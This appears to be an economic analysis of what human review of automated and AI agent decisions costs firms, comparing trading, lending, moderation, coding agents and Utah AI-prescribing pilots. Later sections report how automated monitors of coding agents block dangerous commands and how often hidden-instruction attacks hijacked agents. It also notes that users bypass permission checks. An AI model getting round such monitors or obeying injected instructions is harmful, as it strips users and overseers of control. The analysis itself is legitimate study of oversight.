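The prices people pay for speed also help estimate the value of time. Anthropic sells a fast mode that makes its model Opus 5 up to 2.5 times faster for $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and $50 per million output tokens, double the standard price listed in *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026). If a ten-minute job costs $1 at standard speed, a customer who gets the full speedup pays another $1 to finish six minutes sooner, or $10 per hour saved. When fast mode launched for an earlier model, it cost up to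 six times the standard rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. At six times the rate, the same job would cost an extra $50 per hour saved. These prices give a minimum estimate of what time is worth to customers who buy the mode, but they are little evidence of what it is worth to everyone else. Anthropic recommends standard speed for long jobs that run unattended.

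Sensitivity to delay doesn't transfer well between businesses. *Making customers wait can be costly* (Roberto, 2012) describes research by Allon, Federgruen and Pierson on fast-food drive-throughs. To make up for one more second of waiting, a restaurant would have to take as much as five cents off a meal that costs between $2.25 and $6. At five cents a second, the half day that software saved on a car loan would be worth $2,160 to the borrower, but the borrower already has the car by then, so the delay probably matters much less.

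The formula also assumes that every hour of delay does the same damage. *Need for Speed*, a study of online shopping, found that each additional slowdown of a website had less effect. But Columbia Business School's *In Delivery Time Battle, Customers Don’t Always Need Faster* reports that speeding up slow deliveries raises demand more than speeding up fast ones. On compar:IA, most of the lost questions came from the longest fifth of waits. These are very different kinds of waiting, so the results may not conflict, but they do mean that a firm should use an estimate based on delays about as long as its own.

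There seems to be no estimate of how many loan applicants withdraw because they have to wait for an underwriter. A lender could produce one by delaying a random sample of finished decisions by an hour or a day and counting how many applicants withdraw.

### When review limits output

A firm whose reviewers can't keep up loses orders it could otherwise have filled:

lost profit = (orders received − review capacity / share of items reviewed) × profit per order

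The formula applies only when the part in parentheses is positive. In the lender's busy month, 100 applications arrive each day and the three underwriters can read 72. If a quarter of applications become loans and each loan earns $500, an application is worth $125 on average, and the 28 unread applications cost the lender $3,500 a day.

The lender would soon hire two more underwriters to clear the files for $720 a day in wages, and the penalty would drop to that amount once they started work. The value of forgone orders is therefore the right measure only while the lender is hiring and training people, or when no qualified people are available. If applicants wait for their files to be read, the lender hasn't lost their orders, and the cost should be counted under delay.

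Small changes in the share of applications reviewed have a large effect on the loss near the limit. If the underwriters had to read only 80% of applications, the lender could handle 90 a day and would lose $1,250, while at 72% it would lose nothing.

When reviewers refuse a legitimate order, the firm also loses that sale, even if the reviewers have time to spare. If they review 10% of orders and wrongly refuse 2% of those, the firm loses 0.2% of its sales.

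### When the fastest firm wins

In a latency race, a late order earns nothing, so the length of the delay drops out of the formula:

lost revenue = revenue from contested transactions × share of them reviewed × share of wins lost when reviewed

Suppose a trading firm makes a profit of £24 million a year, £12 million of it from races. If a person has to approve every order, the firm loses nearly all of the £12 million, or half its profit. If a person has to approve one race order in ten, it loses £1.2 million. The loss would be somewhat smaller if the firm stopped paying for fast connections it could no longer use.

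Few firms have that much to lose. Aquilina and colleagues found that three firms won about 55% of the London races, worth roughly £11 million a year each on their main estimate. The slower firms outside the top six together won only 18%, but they had posted about 58% of the quotes that the winners took, so a rule that delayed their cancellations would hurt them more than one that delayed their purchases.

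### Four industries compared

For each industry, the table applies these formulas to one firm that keeps a check its rivals have dropped. A measured input comes from records of the activity itself, including companies' own counts. An estimated input depends on a model or comes from a similar activity, and an assumed input is not based on data. Each range comes from varying only the input in the last column.

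| Check | Measured | Estimated | Assumed | Lost profit | Input that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trading:** a person approves every race order | The firm wins about a fifth of races, like London's most successful one | UK race gains of £60 million a year; no wins after human approval | Profit of £24 million a year | 50% (24% to 90%) | UK race gains (£29 million to £108 million) |
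| **Lending:** an underwriter reads every car loan application | 14 applications per loan | Profit of $4,700 per loan | $18 of labor per application; no borrowers lost to waiting | 5% (1% to 21%) | Labor per loan ($41 to $1,000) |
| **Moderation:** a person checks every automated removal | 98 million removals and 189 million users in six months | 65 cents per review | Profit of $10 per user in six months | 3% (2% to 7%) | Profit per user ($5 to $20) |
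| **Coding agents:** a developer answers every permission prompt | None | 8 seconds per prompt | 100 prompts a day; developers' pay equal to the firm's profit | 3% (1% to 25%) | Output lost to prompts (0.7% to 20%) |

The trading result is the largest and has the best data. Its range comes mostly from varying how close together two messages must arrive to count as a race.

In lending, the range is wide because the two labor figures are inconsistent. The $41 is the auto lender's commission per completed loan, while the $1,000 is based on dotData's cost per application. At dotData's pace of about 100 applications a month, an underwriter at the auto lender would earn less than $300 a month in commission. Either the lender's underwriters processed applications much faster, or most of their pay wasn't commission. The $18 in the table is the invented lender's cost per file. Timing real underwriters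 would narrow this range more than anything else. If waiting deterred borrowers as much as it did the clothing retailer's customers, the half-day delay would add only 0.7 percentage points.

The moderation row uses TikTok's figures for the EU and the price per video that Zefr paid its reviewers. The row's range would be wider if that price varied too. Automated removals take effect before the human check, so the row includes labor but no waiting time.

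For coding agents, 100 prompts at eight seconds each take about 13 minutes, or 2.8% of an eight-hour day. To make up the lost time, a firm would have to spend about 3% more on developers, which would reduce its profit by 3% under the table's assumption. The low end of the range assumes 25 prompts a day. The high end assumes that auto mode caused the whole 25% difference in pull requests that Anthropic reports, which nobody has shown. Without that assumption, even 300 prompts a day would take only about 8% of a developer's day. The estimates based on prompt time don't include the hours lost when an agent stops at 10 p.m. and waits until morning, which could matter more than the seconds spent on prompts.

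### How these estimates go wrong

The 25% figure is also an example of the most common error, comparing firms or people who dropped a check with those who kept it. Vorwerck writes that review becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, so the busiest developers may have been the ones who switched to auto mode. If they would have shipped 20% more anyway, auto mode itself added only about 4%, which replaces 25% as the top of the range in the table.

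The penalty for a human step is also overstated when it includes the effects of other differences between two firms. Technology-based lenders saved nine to 15 days on refinancing through their whole business model, while replacing only the underwriter on car loans saved half a day. If a lender's sales were as sensitive to delay as the clothing retailer's, it would lose 13% to 22% of them from a delay of nine to 15 days and 0.7% from a delay of half a day. Likewise, the software's extra profit of about $480 per car loan belongs in a comparison of how well people and software decide. Including it in the cost of human review would greatly overstate that cost.

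It is easy to count the same delay twice without noticing. Any measured gap in output between developers with and without prompts already includes the time spent answering them, so adding eight seconds per prompt would count that time again. Similarly, a lender that hires two extra underwriters to shorten its queue should count their wages and the new, shorter wait. Counting their wages and the old wait would include delay that the new hires removed.

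Finally, trading figures can't be scaled up to longer delays, because the prize in a race is fixed. The average London race was worth £1.85, and the median winner was ahead by 46 microseconds. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about £40,000 per second, which would wrongly put the cost of a half-day delay at £1.7 billion.

### Review only for rare, consequential actions

Three of the four formulas start from the share of items reviewed, and the fourth, for limited output, also depends on it. An AI that preserves human oversight can greatly reduce that share by insisting on approval only for actions with serious consequences.

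Anthropic found that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by AI agents appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made those judgments from limited context, and the share could be quite different at a bank because about half of the actions came from software work. If the translation company's editor reviewed 0.8% of documents instead of 10%, the added cost would fall from 1% of the price to 0.08%, and lost sales from 4% to about 0.3%. Serious cases probably take longer to review, and if each review cost $10 instead of $2, the company would lose 1.6% of its sales.

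A small share of actions can interrupt a large share of jobs. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of needing approval, about 8% of jobs with ten actions would stop for approval at least once, as would about 55% of jobs with 100 actions. In practice, risky actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so fewer jobs would stop. The labor needed for review therefore depends on the share of actions reviewed, but the share of jobs that stop matters more for delay.

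In the coding tool Cursor's Auto-review mode, a small AI model checks doubtful actions. It blocks about 4% of those it checks, but the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Gomes and McPeak, who work for Cursor, report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. They compare this with some business customers that previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked, though that is a share of actions, not chats. If 7% of chats stopped overnight for ten hours, the average chat would take 42 minutes longer, even if the person needed only seconds to answer.

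How much the share falls also depends on which actions count as consequential. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, so a rule covering only irreversible actions might exempt nearly all removals. A trading firm can't take back a completed trade, so the same rule would cover every race order and save the firm nothing. A lender's irreversible step is paying out the money. If its AI required a signature only then, underwriters would read about one application in 14 and the labor per loan would fall from $252 to $18, but no person would see the applications from sound borrowers that the software had rejected.

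## How selective review and common rules change the penalty

The true competitive penalty is the cost of review minus the losses it prevents, which the four formulas leave out.

### When review pays for itself

Suppose an insurer's AI agent settles claims and gets 0.5% of them wrong, at an average loss of $1,000. Out of 1,000 claims, five are wrong. A reviewer who catches half the errors saves $2,500, or $2.50 per claim. Review pays if

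error rate × catch rate × loss per error > labor + delay + false holds

with the costs on the right also measured per item. Suppose they add up to $2 a claim. The table compares this reviewer with one who catches only 13.6% of errors, like the testers who answered Claude Code's permission prompts.

| | Catches 50% | Catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per claim | $2.50 | $0.68 |
| Cost per claim | $2.00 | $2.00 |
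| Net result | Gain of $0.50 | Loss of $1.32 |
| Error rate needed to break even | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Loss per error needed to break even | $800 | $2,941 |

With the first reviewer, the insurer does better than a rival that has no review, so there is no competitive penalty. But if the reviewer also held an extra 2% of the correct claims, at a cost of $25 each, the insurer would lose that 50-cent gain.

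The quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming published a simpler version in 1986, which Baudin (2017) describes. Deming divided the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. The factory should inspect every piece if the share of defective pieces is above that ratio, and none otherwise. For the insurer the ratio is 0.2%, half the break-even rate in the table, because Deming assumed that inspectors catch every defect.

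Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, applies the same reasoning to a single item. Review is worthwhile if q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the probability that the AI is right, r is the probability of an error after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. If errors remain in 0.25% of reviewed claims and a review costs 0.2% of the loss, the insurer should review any claim on which the AI is less than 99.55% likely to be right. The rule is theoretical and requires well-calibrated probabilities from the AI.

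In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the cutoff for review rises in proportion to the cost of the reviewer's time, including the delay to other work.

### Reviewing only the riskiest items

Errors are rarely spread evenly. Suppose 100 of the insurer's 1,000 claims are complicated and contain four of the five errors:

| | Errors | Cost of review | Saving at 50% | Saving at 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
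| 100 complicated claims | 4 | $200 | $2,000 | $544 |
| 900 simple claims | 1 | $1,800 | $500 | $136 |

If the better reviewer reads only the complicated claims, the insurer gains $1,800 instead of $500, and 90% of its customers don't wait. Reviewing only these claims also makes the weaker reviewer worth paying.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that a firm with limited review capacity should choose the cases with the largest expected saving, and stop when the saving reaches zero. These aren't always the cases the AI is least certain about. A $50,000 claim with a 0.1% chance of error has an expected loss of $50, while a $100 claim with a 10% chance has an expected loss of $10.

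The firm also has to find the risky cases. The overall catch rate is the share of errors selected for review multiplied by the reviewer's catch rate. At Meta, a model scores each code change for the risk of a production incident. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flagging 10% of changes and capturing 60% of those that cause incidents. If reviewers caught half of the incident-causing changes that were flagged, they would catch 30% of all such changes while reviewing 10% of the code changes.

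Meta's system has merged more than 331,000 changes, which developers reverted a third as often as other changes and which caused incidents a fiftieth as often. This comparison makes the system look better than it is, because the system accepts only changes that already seem safe. By default, it accepts only the safest 5% of changes written by people.

Selective review misses errors that never trigger a flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food aid program. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, while continuing ordinary review as well brought 25 to theirs. A firm that adopts selective review should therefore keep checking a few unflagged items.

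*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much work selective review saves on six kinds of financial paperwork. When AI tools had to cite sources and state their confidence, people needed to review 49% of the output to keep remaining errors within 1%, and errors stayed within that limit in 17 of 20 setups. Without stated confidence, people had to review everything, but this is true almost by definition because the study let them select only by confidence. On summaries of real filings, stated confidence distinguished correct output from errors barely better than chance.

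Reviewers can also check only part of each item. In Lijo's experiment, AI reviewers who looked up one of nine figures caught 32% of the faulty drafts, much more than a ninth, and those who looked up three caught 48%.

### Reviewing after the fact

If $1.25 of the insurer's $2 review cost is labor and the rest is delay and false holds, reviewing claims after payment costs $1.25, but the insurer then has to recover any money it shouldn't have paid. With the better reviewer, it breaks even if it recovers half of each loss, and it does better than with blocking review if it recovers more than 70%. It can probably recover money from an overpaid repair shop but not from a fraudster.

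Reading one claim in 20 costs about six cents per claim. A sample that small stops very few errors, so it is mainly useful for detecting a rise in the error rate. If the insurer settles 1,000 claims a day and a software update raises the error rate from 0.5% to 2%, the better reviewer finds an error every two days instead of every eight. The insurer might need a week or more to notice the change.

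### Loosening review in stages

Utah is testing a schedule that begins with blocking review. In October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. The AI then issues prescriptions alone, and a physician reviews them daily. Reports differ on whether the 500 patients given for this second stage include the first 100, so it ends at about the 500th or 600th patient. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

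The same schedule saves much less labor at a firm with few patients. If the sample is 5% (an invented figure) and the second stage covers 500 patients, physicians would review 62% of prescriptions at a firm with 1,000 patients but only 11% at one with 10,000.

A short first stage can't rule out rare errors. If physicians find no serious mistakes in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. Finding none in 600 would lower that limit to 0.5%, the insurer's error rate, but only if the physicians never missed a mistake. In *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical advisor told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests would be stronger evidence if outsiders could examine them.

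In another Utah pilot, Legion's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians must agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before monthly sampling begins, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Agreement is an imperfect test, because two doctors can disagree without either being wrong.

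The savings may take a while. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, was still in the first phase of its Utah pilot after about three months, with a licensed practitioner authorizing every request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefits yet. In April the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

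Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that such schedules make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The objection is stronger if a firm can't restore full review when something goes wrong. Meta's system can restore it, because an automated source of code changes loses its eligibility after a single production incident in 60 days. Restoring people's skills may be harder. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a study in which doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4% before they used AI. This was a single before-and-after study, so other changes may explain the drop.

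### Replacing the reviewer with software

Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands. An automated reviewer that stopped the same share of the insurer's errors would save $4.45 per claim, perhaps at a cost of a few cents. Only 0.055% of claims would still be wrong, so a person who read the claims afterward and caught half of the remaining errors would save about 28 cents per claim, at a cost of $2. The average loss per error would have to exceed $7,300 for the person's review to be worth paying for.

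Attacks on coding agents also succeeded less often with automated review, although this result comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. Hidden instructions hijacked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19% of attempts when it ran without checks, and in 5.8% with OpenAI's automated reviewer. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

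The case against automated reviewers is that people stop deciding, and many supporters of human review wanted the step so that people would decide. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose influence as they hand over decisions, even if each decision is a good one, so a higher catch rate doesn't address their concern.

But a person who approves a dangerous command 86% of the time isn't exercising much control either, so replacing that approval with software gives up little human judgment. Replacing approval of an agent's plan would give up much more, because users reject plans far more often. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and engineers at Adobe and Nuro review the finished code that agents write in auto mode.

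Someone also has to write the automated reviewer's rules. Anthropic sets the defaults for auto mode, and customers can add actions that it must never approve. Customers who add such rules make those decisions in advance, as a broker does by setting a credit limit, and Anthropic's defaults apply to everything else.

A firm can calculate the net cost of keeping a person as the decision-maker. For the insurer, each human review costs $2 and saves 28 cents, for a net cost of about $1.72 per claim. As automated reviewers improve, human review saves less and the net cost approaches $2, so the errors prevented would do less to justify an oversight-preserving AI that required a human signature.

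### Rules that bind every rival

The $1.72 cost puts the insurer at a disadvantage only if its rivals avoid it. Before adopting the market access rule, the SEC warned that competition could force cautious brokers to drop their checks. Requiring every broker to run checks removes most of that pressure.

If the translation company alone pays for an editor, it loses 3.2% of its sales. If a law makes every translation company pay for one too, each raises its price partly because of its own costs and partly because its rivals raise theirs. With the pass-through figures for Belgian manufacturers, prices rise by the full 1.33% that the editor adds to costs. No company gains customers from another, but if buyers order 0.5% less translation for each 1% rise in the general price (an invented figure), every company loses about 0.7% of its sales.

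Foreign rivals can undo this where customers can easily buy abroad, as they can with translation. A law can cover everyone who sells in the country, wherever they are based, but domestic firms would still bear the extra cost when they compete in other markets.

Exemptions have a similar effect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product if the industry's regulator agrees, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. If a physician's review cost $12.50 (five minutes at a hypothetical $150 an hour), a competitor without Nolla's exemption would pay more for one review than the $4.99 Nolla charges for a subscription. Hooper Lundy lists similar programs in Texas, Arizona and Delaware. States can waive only their own rules, but a 2025 Senate bill would allow waivers of federal rules for up to ten years.

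A law also has little effect if breaking it costs less than obeying it. Suppose review costs a firm a net $2 million a year, and each year the regulator fines one in ten violators $5 million. A violator's expected fine is $500,000 a year, so ignoring the law saves a firm an average of $1.5 million a year.

Finally, a law that requires a reviewer's signature but doesn't say how carefully the reviewer must read still lets firms compete by reviewing faster. A lender whose underwriters spend 20 minutes on each file would still be at a disadvantage to one whose underwriters spend two.

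### Keeping review without a rule

Some firms may keep review even if no law requires it, because they would pay for the mistakes. The break-even rule counts only losses that the firm bears. Suppose 0.5% of prescriptions are wrong, each error costs the patient $1,000, and a reviewer catches half the errors. If the firm pays $100 of that cost, the reviewer saves it 25 cents per prescription. If it pays the full $1,000, the reviewer saves it $2.50.

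Utah has kept that incentive. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. Nolla still plans to move from approving every prescription to checking samples, so liability evidently isn't enough to keep blocking review for low-risk treatments. Liability may help explain why the company sends requests for oral medication to its clinicians, although the state also influenced the pilot's limits.

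Insurance could work the same way if insurers charged more to firms that drop review. A firm can check whether they do by asking an insurer of AI errors for two quotes, one with human review and one without. The quotes would have to differ by about $1.7 million a year to offset the $1.72 per claim for a firm that handles a million claims a year.

The evidence that customers want checks is mixed at best. Many trading firms once chose brokers that didn't check their orders, and many Claude Code users bypass permission checks, even though such checks partly protect the customers themselves. Patients may care more about having a doctor involved. Legion's AI must pass a case to a clinician whenever a patient asks, so the share who ask would directly measure how much patients want a person involved.

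Lenders offer better evidence that firms keep people by choice. Fifth Third Bank kept underwriters for every car loan while some competitors used almost none, so the law can't have been the reason. The Chinese small-business lender brought its loan officers back because they added profit, a simpler motive than liability or customer trust.
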